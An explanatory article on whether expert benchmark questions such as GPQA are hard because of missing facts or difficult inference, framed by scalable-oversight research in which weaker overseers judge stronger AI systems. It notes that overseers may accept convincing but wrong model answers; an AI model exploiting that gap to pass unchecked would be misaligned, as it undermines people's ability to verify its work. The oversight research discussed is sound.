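# Recall-bound and reasoning-bound difficulty in graduate-level question sets

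## What do recall-bound and reasoning-bound mean, and why does the difference matter for oversight?

A question is recall-bound for a person who fails it because they lack a fact. It is reasoning-bound if they have every relevant fact but still fail because the inference from those facts to the answer is too long or too difficult. The distinction matters in research on scalable oversight, where researchers look for methods that let weaker supervisors reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems. They often test these methods on expert-level exam questions, and it is not obvious which kind of difficulty those questions contain.

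Developers train and check AI systems partly by having people read answers and mark them good or bad. This works as long as the reader can tell which answers are good. Once a system answers questions that the reader could not have answered, the reader may give a wrong but convincing answer the same mark as a right one. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

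When Bowman and colleagues wrote, no system broadly exceeded human ability, so nobody could practice overseeing one. They based their experimental design, called sandwiching, on a substitute that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Sandwiching needs a task on which a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The non-expert participants understand the task and try in good faith to get reliable answers from the model, but they cannot do the task unaided. The model has most or all of the ability the task requires, but may not reliably use it as asked. The expert evaluators could do the task themselves, but they take part only at the end, when they grade the result. Until then, the non-experts may not consult them or read anything they have written.

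Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of debunked research and social-media talk. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical journal. Clinicians would check the results only after those people were convinced they had succeeded. If a method repeatedly passes that check on many tasks, there is some reason to trust it on tasks where no expert exists to check the results.

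Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts as people who "are missing some crucial skills or knowledge". Either lack gives the model an advantage over the participants, so the experiment can be set up without separating the two. The distinction matters more when interpreting the result, because a method that helps people who lack facts might do nothing for people who cannot follow an argument. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial came to trust the model's facts but distrust its long chains of reasoning.

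Much of the evidence comes from a few question sets. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from practice exams. GPQA, from 2023, has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be too hard for skilled people from other fields, even with web access. Leading models now score about 95% on its 198-question Diamond subset, according to Vals AI's leaderboard *GPQA Diamond* (2026). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), usually shortened to HLE, has 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of subjects.

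The descriptions that accompany these question sets do not establish what makes them hard. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted MMLU to test both world knowledge and problem solving. Vals AI describes GPQA as demanding reasoning "rather than fact recall or search", and Phan and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer quickly by searching the internet. But resistance to search is weak evidence that a question requires reasoning, because a sufficiently obscure fact is also hard to find.

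### Two tests

The cleanest way to find out why a solver failed is to change one thing and let the solver try again.

One test is to give the relevant facts to a solver that has failed an item. If the solver then succeeds, the item was recall-bound for that solver, and if it still fails with every relevant fact supplied, the item was reasoning-bound. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this test to language models in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They treat a gain from supplied facts as a sign of a knowledge bottleneck and persistent errors as a sign of limits in reasoning. The test depends on what counts as a fact, since any solver could succeed if given the answer. Li and colleagues therefore supply only what they call knowledge ingredients, which are standalone statements that hold beyond the question and contain neither the answer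 nor steps specific to it.

A solver who fails because a fact is missing may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to recall it. Li and colleagues point out that better performance when the facts are supplied does not by itself show which happened.

The other change is to allow more time and more working steps. This could mean an afternoon and a pad of paper for a person, or a longer chain of thought (the intermediate steps written before an answer) for a model. Li and colleagues used this idea as a filter, keeping the questions that a model got wrong when limited to a few steps but right when allowed many. They reasoned that the model had access to the same knowledge both times, so the extra inference probably made the difference.

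An invented biology question illustrates recall-bound difficulty. A short messenger RNA in a human mitochondrion has the sequence AUG CUA UGA GGC UAA. How many amino acids does the finished chain contain? A student who knows only the standard genetic code reads the letters in threes, takes UGA to mean "stop", and answers two. The right answer is four, because in human mitochondria UGA codes for the amino acid tryptophan, and the chain continues until UAA. The student could not work out this exception by thinking longer about the standard code, but one sentence of information would supply it. The student also has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, so the wrong answer is likely to be a confident one.

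The other item comes from physics. Eleven one-ohm resistors form the edges of a cube with one edge missing. What is the resistance between the two corners that the missing edge would have joined? The difficulty is in applying two facts from school physics, Ohm's law and the rule that as much current leaves a junction as enters it.

Put one of the two corners at 1 volt and the other at 0. Because the resistors are equal, the voltage at each of the six remaining corners is the average of the voltages at its three neighbors. That makes six unknowns, which symmetry cuts to two. Let *d* be the voltage at the two corners next to the 1-volt corner, and *h* the voltage at the corner that neighbors both of those. The matching corners on the far side then sit at 1 − *d* and 1 − *h*, and the averaging rule gives

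4*d* = 2 + *h* and 4*h* = 1 + 2*d*.

So *d* = 9/14 and *h* = 8/14. The current leaving the 1-volt corner through its two resistors is 2 × (1 − 9/14) = 5/7 of an ampere, so the resistance is 7/5, or 1.4 ohms. A student who can't solve this in two minutes gains nothing from a reminder of Ohm's law, but might well solve it in an hour.

Crossing the two remedies gives four cells.

| | More time and steps would be enough | More time and steps would not be enough |
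|---|---|---|
| **The facts alone would be enough** | The solver could look the fact up or work it out | The solver needs the fact and cannot work it out (the mitochondrial item) |
| **The facts alone would not be enough** | The solver has the facts and needs longer to use them (the cube, for a patient student) | The solver needs both remedies together, or is beyond the help of either |

By the definitions above, the top row is recall-bound and the bottom row is reasoning-bound. The bottom right cell covers two different cases. Suppose the cube were made of bars of a named alloy and the question gave only their dimensions. The student would then need both the alloy's resistivity, which can't be deduced, and time to solve the network. A student who can't solve simultaneous equations would fail the original cube even with the laws supplied and plenty of time. Only a trial that supplies facts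 and time together can distinguish these cases.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the remedies as distinct. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied eight language models of up to 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. They cut failed attempts off partway and added either a nudge to reconsider (such as "Wait, is that correct?"), relevant information that stopped short of the answer, or information from an unrelated problem. The relevant information helped much more than the nudge at points where no sampled continuation had reached the right answer, and the unrelated information did little. Further reflection helped mainly where some continuations were already succeeding. Lee and colleagues call the first situation a knowledge bottleneck and the second an execution bottleneck. They also found that the remedies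 complemented each other, since information could make the right answer reachable and reflection then helped the model settle on it.

Their categories do not quite match those in the table. They sorted the points by whether any continuation had succeeded, so they also classed problems as knowledge bottlenecks when the inference was beyond the model. The only rule for the information they supplied was that it could not reveal the answer. This was looser than Li and colleagues' rule, so some of the gain may have come from hints about method.

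The line between the rows is not sharp either. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval from reasoning by how much a solver must transform information to reach an answer. Retrieval requires little or no transformation, while reasoning composes or transforms information through operations such as calculation, comparison or inference. Since most tasks need some of both, the paper places tasks on a continuum and describes only their dominant tendencies. *Reasoning-bound* also covers more than one weakness. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark that breaks each solution into units, separates models that cannot carry out individual units from models that can carry out each unit but fail to chain them.

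A reasoning-bound item can look easy. Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to spell out PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, and it listed the operations correctly. But given "(1 + 1) × 2 =", it answered 3 instead of 4. The model could reproduce the rule but not reliably apply it, so a reminder of the rule would probably not have helped.

### The label belongs to the item and the solver together

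Physics teachers often set the complete cube, with all twelve resistors, and some people remember that the resistance across one of its edges is 7/12 of an ohm. Anyone who remembers this can solve the missing-edge version in one line, without the student's hour of algebra. The complete cube is the eleven-resistor network with a one-ohm resistor in parallel, so 12/7 = 1 + 1/*R*, and *R* = 7/5.

In cognitive load theory, educational psychologists measure a task's complexity by how many interrelated elements a person must hold in mind at once. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, give the example of the equation 2*x* + 5 = 3. For a novice, it may contain more than twelve interacting elements, too many for working memory. An expert can retrieve the equation and its solution from long-term memory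 as a single element. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, conclude that a measure of complexity has to account for both the material and the person's knowledge. They also separate two sources of difficulty that resemble recall-bound and reasoning-bound difficulty. The symbols of the periodic table are hard to learn because there are so many of them, though a student can learn them one at a time. An equation has few parts, but the student must deal with them all at once.

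The same dependence complicates the fact-supplying test. "The resistance across an edge of a complete one-ohm cube is 7/12 of an ohm" is a general, standalone statement, so it could pass as a knowledge ingredient. If an experimenter supplies it, the item becomes close to recall-bound, but if they supply nothing beyond Ohm's law, the item stays reasoning-bound. One of the worked examples in the GPQA prompt that Vals AI reproduces has the same ambiguity. It asks how many independent states share the energy of the third excited level of a three-dimensional oscillator. A physicist may remember the formula (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which gives ten for *n* = 3. Someone without the formula can get the same answer by counting the ways to share three units of energy among three directions. Before running the test, experimenters have to decide how much ready-made theory counts as a fact, and different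 decisions will give different shares of recall-bound items in the same question set.

Training can change whether a question is recall-bound or reasoning-bound for an AI model. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The inexperienced model may have to search for a solution to the next problem step by step, while the experienced one completes a familiar pattern. Other questions can only be answered from recall. Nwadike and colleagues cite an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A reader who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it from the question.

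How much a supplied fact helps also depends on the solver's ability. Lee and colleagues found that smaller models generally gained less from relevant information than larger ones did. The same item can therefore be recall-bound for a strong solver that needs only the fact and reasoning-bound for a weaker one that cannot use it.

In oversight, the difficulty that matters is the overseer's. If a model does better on a question when it writes a longer chain of thought, that is evidence about what the model needed, but a biologist who has to judge the model's physics answer may be missing something else.

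The difference also affects how an overseer can use an explanation. If the model answers "four" to the mitochondrial question and adds that UGA codes for tryptophan there, the overseer has the missing fact but needs an outside source to confirm it. If the model answers "1.4 ohms" to the cube question and lists the voltage at every corner, an overseer who could never have found those numbers can still check that each one is the average of its three neighbors. So a reasoning-bound answer is sometimes easier to verify than a recall-bound one, but only when it has a short check. A derivation of several hundred steps with one subtle error may not have one.

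## Why do skilled non-experts with web access still fail?

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". To test whether the questions were Google-proof, its creators paid skilled people from other fields to attempt each one with web access, and most attempts failed. So the answers are hard to look up, but it is much less clear what the non-experts were missing.

David Rein, who led the project, came to it through scalable oversight. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein described that problem as how to trust a model's work on tasks that would take a person a long time or need expertise the person lacks. A non-expert could fail for either reason, and the team's tests did not separate the two.

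### How the team tested the questions

In a post on NYU's website, Rein writes that two experts in the relevant field and three non-experts attempted each question, and that the question's writer could revise it once, after the first expert had commented. Rein budgeted roughly 20 minutes for each non-expert attempt, but the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on average, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

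Experts gave the same answer as the question writer 65% of the time on the full, unfiltered set of questions. Some of the disagreement could be the writer's fault, so the team read every expert's response. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). The other 26% may include faulty questions as well as sound ones that an expert got wrong without describing the mistake.

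Non-experts scored 34%, according to a passage by GPQA's makers that a post on the newsletter From the New World quotes.

The Diamond subset contains questions that most of the non-experts got wrong and that either both experts answered correctly or one did while the other made a clear mistake. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that experts scored 81.3% on it. That score overstates their accuracy because the questions were selected using the expert validators' own answers. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites a lower figure from OpenAI, 69.7% for people with PhDs.

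### Correcting for guesses

Someone who picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 34% overstates what the non-experts could do. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

Non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, and experts answered 65%. If both groups guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, non-experts knew the answer to (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75, or 12%, of the questions, and experts knew (0.65 − 0.25)/0.75, or 53%. About 22 of every 34 correct answers from non-experts would then be lucky guesses, compared with about 12 of every 65 from experts.

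The correction for guessing assumes that a solver either knows the answer or has no idea, but real solvers often know enough to rule out an option. If the non-experts could always discard one option and guessed among the other three, they would get 33% right by luck, and the share they knew would drop to about 1%. Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect, because a solver who falls for them does worse than chance. If non-experts were right on only 20% of the questions they didn't know, the share they knew would be 17.5%.

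So the 12% is a rough estimate, but the non-experts clearly knew less than the experts did. Even if the non-experts had guessed none of their correct answers, they would have known 34% of the answers, well short of the experts' 53%.

"Knowing" an answer here means remembering it, finding it online or working it out. The correction estimates how often the non-experts succeeded in any of these ways, but it doesn't explain why they failed the rest of the time.

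### What a failed attempt would look like

The filter doesn't distinguish between a non-expert who never found the right page and one who found it quickly but misapplied it. Three attempts are also a small sample. If half of all skilled non-experts could answer a question, there is still an even chance that at least two of the three who try it will get it wrong, so some questions probably passed the filter by luck.

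The team read the experts' responses to learn why they disagreed with the writer. Rein reports no similar reading of the non-experts' responses, which would show why they failed. A researcher who had a record of each validator's searches and a written explanation of each answer could look for at least five causes of failure.

| Why the attempt failed | What the search log would show | What the explanation would show |
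|---|---|---|
| The fact is not online | Precise queries in the field's own terms, but no page that answers them | The solver names the missing fact and reports not finding it |
| The solver does not know what to search for | Broad queries, or phrases copied from the question; the key term never appears | A guess, or a confident answer from a rule that doesn't apply |
| The solver finds the fact but cannot apply it | A visit to a page that states the fact | The right fact, followed by a wrong conclusion |
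| The derivation is too long | Little searching after the first few minutes | Correct early steps, then an error or a dead end |
| Time runs out | Useful pages still turning up when the attempt stops | A sound approach, left unfinished |

An item is normally recall-bound for a solver who fails because the fact is not online or because they never think to look for it. It is reasoning-bound for a solver who has the fact but can't apply it, or who gets lost in the derivation. Running out of time can happen with either kind of item, since the solver may have spent that time searching or calculating.

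Real logs would be harder to interpret. A solver may open the right page, not recognize that it is useful, and keep searching. The rest of that log would look like the log of someone who never found the page, so a researcher would need the explanation as well.

### Evidence on the causes

Failing to find an answer online does not show that the facts behind it are missing from the web. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) selected 319 questions from a medical exam set, keeping only those whose answers did not appear on the first page of Google results. They had also chosen most of the questions because GPT-4 got them wrong. Clinicians who could search the web spent a median of 29 minutes per question, and each agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Yet the questions came from material for medical licensing exams, so most of the facts behind them are presumably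 in textbooks and on the web. A search engine can return those facts without returning a diagnosis for the patient in the question.

There is better evidence that people fail because they don't know what to look for. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to novices, some with language models and some with only the web. The web-only group answered correctly about 5% of the time overall, against more than 17% for the group with models. Several of the tests required people to pick out every true statement in a list, so the 5% can't be compared with GPQA's 34%. On one set of long virology tasks, where everyone received the key published paper at the start, the web-only novices scored 58% and those with models 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

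Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper turned a problem of finding literature into one of interpreting it. If so, much of the web-only group's trouble elsewhere lay in finding the right source. But other differences complicate the comparison. The people who did the virology tasks had scientific backgrounds and could program, while those who took the shorter tests came from subjects such as English and philosophy. The researchers also accidentally omitted a required section from the virology instructions, and some models refused to help with the virology tasks.

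The same study casts some doubt on the idea that non-experts fail for lack of time. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours, and the web-only group's scores stayed largely flat over that time. People who were on the right track and only needed longer should have improved. Scores could stay flat because people don't know what to search for, but also because they can't use what they find.

People can fail to answer a question even when they have the relevant evidence in front of them. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files in crime, finance and medicine, includes a trial in which three people answered 60 questions, ten in each of six categories. They received a packet of the relevant evidence with each question, so the trial separated failure to apply a fact from failure to find it. They were right 90% of the time when they had to retrieve a dated fact, but only 37%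 of the time when they had to work out what would have happened if something had been different. Across the categories, average time per question rose from 3 minutes to 15, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 3% to 24%. Ten questions per category is very few, and case files are not graduate science.

Some failures have little to do with the question. Rein now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do and pays people to attempt long technical tasks. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), he says these people may fail because they have the wrong background, get bored, decide the task is too hard, or give up early to move on to tasks more likely to earn a bonus. METR therefore uses only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes. As Rein puts it, "success on a task is in fact a lot more information than failure".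 GPQA's filter for difficulty depends on failures, though the bonuses and the 35-minute average suggest that most of its non-experts made a real effort.

A non-expert may also be marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken. Recchia and colleagues had new experts go through the 198 Diamond questions, and they marked seven as unreliable after disagreements with the question writers. Seven is too few to explain much of the non-experts' failure on Diamond. Faulty keys could matter more in the unfiltered collection, where, by Rein's estimate, up to about a quarter of the questions could contain mistakes.

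### Is GPQA a test of narrow expertise?

Sources differ on whether GPQA tests knowledge, reasoning or both. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, lists it under "Knowledge", while *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) calls it a "knowledge-intensive reasoning" task. The From the New World post "GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark" argues that it doesn't measure reasoning at all.

GPQA's makers called a question Google-proof if highly skilled and well-motivated people could not answer it. The post describes these validators as PhD candidates in other fields, so they were presumably good at reasoning but lacked training in the question's field. It concludes that GPQA is by definition a test of "highly specific domain expertise". On this view, a high score shows that a model can retrieve information better than a search engine, and it would be a mistake to credit the model with reasoning above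 the human level. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for presenting GPQA as a reasoning benchmark.

Experts did far better than skilled non-experts, so answering the questions must depend on something that comes with training in the field. Similarly, Rein was asked on AXRP about measuring a task's difficulty by people's chance of success, and expected that measure to track how much expertise the task requires. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take suitably qualified people, because it wants to factor out expertise.

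But expertise also includes methods that take practice. In the same interview, the host, Daniel Filan, compares multiplying 67 by 34 with solving a simple kind of differential equation. Either takes a couple of minutes for someone who can do it. Filan suggests that one might attribute the equation's extra difficulty to background knowledge, but that knowledge is mostly a method. A novice can find an explanation of the method within seconds and still fail to carry it out, because it relies on other techniques that take practice. Physicists and chemists spend years learning methods like this, and a clever person from another field hasn't had that practice.

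The non-experts' web access also weakens the post's conclusion. If they had lacked only facts that a competent search would find, they should have found many of them in 35 minutes. Their failure shows that simple lookup wouldn't produce most of the answers. It doesn't show whether they couldn't find a fact or couldn't make an inference, so it doesn't support calling GPQA a reasoning benchmark either.

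The mix of recall and reasoning probably varies by subject. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* suggests that many of the physics problems need several fairly simple mathematical steps, while those in chemistry and biology may depend more on knowledge or on field-specific steps, such as breaking down a chemical reaction. Breaking down a reaction is a form of inference, but people learn it by studying chemistry, so it doesn't clearly belong under either "expertise" or "reasoning".

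The experts' own mistakes also help explain why these questions are hard. If the 81.3% on Diamond counts both experts on every question, then one of the two was wrong on about 37% of the subset, or 74 questions. Under the selection rules, these were clear mistakes on questions that the other expert answered correctly. Some may have come from gaps in knowledge, since Rein notes that even experts in the same subfield can know different things. Others were slips by people who knew the facts. In a comment under the From the New World post, a reader with a PhD in organic chemistry suspected that most chemists with the same degree could not have answered one organic chemistry question without writing out every case, and perhaps not even then.

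### A question with both kinds of difficulty

One physics question, which drew criticism on Twitter, shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes even within a single item. It is about quantum channels, which describe mathematically how processes such as noise change a quantum state. Physicists can write a channel as a set of matrices called Kraus operators. For the probabilities to keep adding up to 1, these must satisfy a completeness condition: multiply each matrix *K* by its conjugate transpose *K*†, add up the products, and the result must be the identity matrix,

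Σ *K*†*K* = *I*.

In Rein's NYU post, one of the question's two expert validators admits to "a careless mistake". The expert adds that most people's first impulse would be to calculate, but that a solver could have found the answer by elimination, checking which options satisfied completeness and one other standard condition.

That expert evidently knew the condition, so supplying it would have changed nothing. A non-expert might not know that the condition exists, but it is easy to find, and the other expert's comments link to an encyclopedia page about it. A non-expert with that page open would still need to realize that a test for valid operators can replace the derivation, and then do the matrix arithmetic for each option. Someone who got stuck there might succeed if told to check each option for completeness. But Li and colleagues' rule for knowledge ingredients would exclude this hint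 because it is advice about how to solve the question. By that rule, the item is reasoning-bound for this solver, even though one sentence of help might be enough.

Solving by elimination also depends on the multiple-choice format. Without a list of options, the solver would have to derive the operators. A non-expert who could rule out only some options would make a partly informed guess, which the correction for guessing does not account for.

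The question also contained errors. The other expert pointed out that its wording assigned Kraus operators to a state, when only channels have them, and Rein reports that one of the coefficients was also wrong. A physicist told Rein that the intended answer was still recognizable from completeness and another general property of channels, so someone trained in the field could see past the errors. A non-expert who calculated correctly from the text as written might have found that none of the options matched.

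## How can one tell which kind of difficulty a question set contains?

Reading an item closely, as with the quantum-channel question, can suggest why people fail it, but this is too slow for a whole question set. Researchers have tried two faster methods. One is to label each item by what its solution seems to require, which is quick enough to cover thousands of questions. The other is to apply the fact-supplying test to the whole set and count how many errors disappear. This takes more work than labeling but fits the definitions of *recall-bound* and *reasoning-bound* more closely.

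### Labeling the items

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) labeled each of 7,340 multiple-choice questions for knowledge demand and application demand. The questions come from three Korean collections, which cover language and culture, professional licensing and technical qualifications. Knowledge demand runs from K0, where the question contains everything the solver needs, through everyday knowledge (K1) and school knowledge (K2) to specialist knowledge (K3). Application demand is how hard it is to connect that knowledge to the case in the question.

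| Level | What the solver has to do | Example from the Korean questions |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall a fact that is itself the answer | How many justices sit on the Constitutional Court? |
| A1 | Apply a rule whose condition the question states | Who decides custody when divorcing parents cannot agree? |
| A2 | Work out whether the case meets the rule's condition | How can someone with very large savings keep all of them protected? |
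| A3 | Choose between rules that compete to govern the case | Which royal policy fits a passage about the powers of a chief minister? |

In the A2 example, the rule is that deposit insurance covers savings up to a limit at each bank. The solver has to infer that very large savings exceed the limit and that splitting them among several banks would protect the full amount.

Kim and colleagues found that 61.7% of the questions required specialist knowledge and 61.1% required only recall. The two groups overlapped in 39.6% of the questions, which required only the recall of a specialist fact. Only 12.7% required both specialist knowledge and a choice between competing rules. Recall-only questions made up 50.6% of the licensing exams and 73.6% of the technical ones.

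OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned these labels. Kim and colleagues worried that it would misjudge specialist questions in Korean, so they first gave it the correct answer to each question and had it write a worked solution, then gave it that solution when it chose the labels. To check the labels, two people independently labeled 60 of the questions. Agreement is reported below using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The percentages show how often the labels matched exactly.

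| Who is compared | Knowledge demand | Application demand |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.63 (68.3%) | 0.60 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 with worked solutions, and the people | 0.56 (56.7%) | 0.69 (69.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 without worked solutions, and the people | 0.67 (68.3%) | 0.47 (45.0%) |

Even the two people chose the same application level only 57% of the time. Giving GPT-5.4 the worked solutions improved its application labels but made its knowledge labels worse. Kim and colleagues used the solutions for both, so the 39.6% figure depends partly on the worse knowledge labels. With the solutions, GPT-5.4 tended to label knowledge as school-level when the people considered it specialist, so the true share may be higher.

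Medical question sets also seem to lean toward recall. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to classify questions as knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy, using MedXpertQA, a question set that experts had already labeled this way. On 100 questions held back from training, half of each kind, the classifier matched the existing labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert matched them 79% of the time. The classifier marked 32.8% of the questions across 11 medical and biological question sets, including parts of GPQA and HLE, as reasoning-heavy.

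The classifier's mistakes could shift the 32.8% figure noticeably. An expert labeled 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA and agreed with the classifier on 85% of them. The classifier had marked half of those 100 as reasoning-heavy. If the disagreements were split evenly between the two halves, the expert would have marked about 38% of all the questions as reasoning-heavy (0.85 × 32.8 + 0.15 × 67.2).

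The classifier may also have learned to recognize length rather than reasoning. Reasoning-heavy medical questions tend to be long because they describe a patient. Thapa and colleagues found that a formula using only word count was right 72% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on a balanced test, so using length alone would give 22 of the classifier's 31 points above chance. The question about the cube of resistors is only two sentences long, so a rule based on length would probably misclassify it.

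### Why labels can mislead

Labeling a question as recall or reasoning leaves out what the solver already knows. One of Thapa and colleagues' examples of a reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with small pupils, and the question asks for the best treatment. These signs fit poisoning by an organophosphate pesticide, which doctors treat with atropine. A doctor who has treated such a case may recognize it at once. But the question is recall-bound for a student who has never learned the signs. That student could think for an hour without finding the answer, but would probably find it after reading one or two sentences about organophosphates.

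In Kim and colleagues' data, a question's label only loosely predicts how a model fails on it. They collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean language models and had GPT-5.4 identify the main cause of each. On recall-only questions, 69.8% of the errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge, but in 21.1% the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. On A3 questions, where application should be the difficulty, knowledge failures (44.8%) were about as common as application failures (44.0%).

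Diagnosing each error separately doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues took 702 questions that models had failed, gave two of the models the correct knowledge, and had them try again. The two models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had attributed to a misremembered fact, and 75.9% and 78.9% of those it had attributed to misjudging the scope or conditions of a correctly stated rule. A second attempt alone would have fixed some errors, but the results suggest that many of the apparent failures of application were recall-bound.

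Li and colleagues object to trained classifiers on similar grounds, because a classifier's label does not separate what the tested model knows from how well it reasons.

Another approach is to measure the solver's knowledge and reasoning separately and see which better predicts success. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested AI agents this way on simulated research tasks in eight scientific fields. They wrote knowledge questions and reasoning questions for each field and used the answers to estimate three models' abilities. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. With only three models, though, reasoning ability is hard to separate from other differences between the models, and the paper's abstract attributes the same 41.4% to the underlying model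 as a whole. Someone also had to decide which questions tested knowledge and which tested reasoning, so this approach shares some of the problems of labeling.

### Supplying the facts

Li and colleagues call their version of the facts-supplied test KRUX. It works in three steps.

1. A model answers the question and writes out its reasoning. The main source was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model trained to reason at length.
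2. A second prompt gives that reasoning, without the question, to an extractor, which is usually DeepSeek-R1 again. The extractor turns every fact, definition, mechanism or relationship in the reasoning into a knowledge ingredient.
3. The tested model receives the ingredients followed by the question, and answers it. Li and colleagues repeated this step with the ingredients in five random orders and averaged the scores.

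The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also made reasoning-tuned versions of each model by training it on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to hundreds of thousands of problems in mathematics, in science and technology, or in both.

The ingredients could give away the answer, so Li and colleagues inspected those from 300 samples of reasoning. They found none that referred to details of the question, revealed the answer or added anything missing from the original reasoning. They also gave each model ingredients extracted from its own reasoning. If the extractor had added new facts or steps, the scores should have changed. On GPQA, Qwen's score went from 35.27% to 34.24% and Llama's from 28.13% to 29.06%, changes about as large as the variation between random orders.

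DeepSeek-R1's ingredients made a much larger difference, as these GPQA scores show.

| Version of the model | Qwen without R1's facts | Qwen with R1's facts | Llama without R1's facts | Llama with R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.27% | 47.19% | 28.13% | 43.57% |
| Tuned on mathematics | 39.47% | 53.53% | 36.16% | 53.75% |
| Tuned on science | 41.63% | 52.50% | 38.95% | 53.17% |
| Tuned on both | 40.81% | 54.46% | 39.43% | 54.73% |

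The original Qwen got 64.73% of the questions wrong. The facts raised its score by 11.92 points, so they removed 11.92/64.73, or about 18%, of its errors. For Llama, the share is 15.44/71.87, or about 21%. These shares are net, because the extra text may have turned some right answers into wrong ones. Correcting for guesses would not change the shares, since the correction scales the errors before and after by the same factor.

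Li and colleagues nevertheless call the retrieval of relevant knowledge a key bottleneck. Their main evidence is that the original models, when given DeepSeek-R1's facts, outscored the best tuned models without those facts, by 47.19% to 41.63% for Qwen and 43.57% to 39.43% for Llama. The gains are also large relative to the models' initial scores. After correction for guessing, the facts raised Llama's score from about 4% to 25% and Qwen's from 14% to 30%. Supplying knowledge can therefore be the most effective single remedy and still leave most of the errors in place.

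The remaining errors may still be recall-bound, because the ingredients may be incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 gets some GPQA questions wrong, and its reasoning on those may omit or misstate a crucial fact. It may also rely on unstated facts that a smaller model lacks. The gain also depends on which model extracts the ingredients. The original Qwen scored 13.0 points higher with ingredients extracted by DeepSeek-R1 than with its own, 11.7 higher with those extracted by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 8.5 higher with those extracted by a mid-sized Qwen3 model.

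### Do facts and reasoning training fix the same questions?

Facts and training together added about as many points as the sum of their separate gains. For the Llama tuned on both kinds of problem, the facts alone added 15.4 points and the training alone added 11.3, a sum of 26.7, while the two together added 26.6. For Qwen, the separate gains were 11.9 and 5.5 points, which sum to 17.5 when added before rounding, and the joint gain was 19.2.

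The comparison says something about how the remedies overlap. Leave aside any answers that went from right to wrong. A question that either remedy would fix counts twice in the sum of the separate gains but only once in the joint gain. A question that needs both remedies counts only in the joint gain. Therefore

joint gain − sum of separate gains = questions needing both − questions that either would fix.

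The difference is about +1.7 points for Qwen and −0.1 for Llama. So about as many questions needed both remedies as could have been solved with either one alone, though whether both groups were large or small can't be determined from the scores.

For the models tuned only on mathematics, the joint gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains by about 2 points in both families, while for those tuned only on science it fell short by about 1 point. Training on science problems may have already taught the models some of the facts in the ingredients, so the ingredients added less. But most of the scores with ingredients vary by 1 or 2 points between orderings, so the pattern could be noise.

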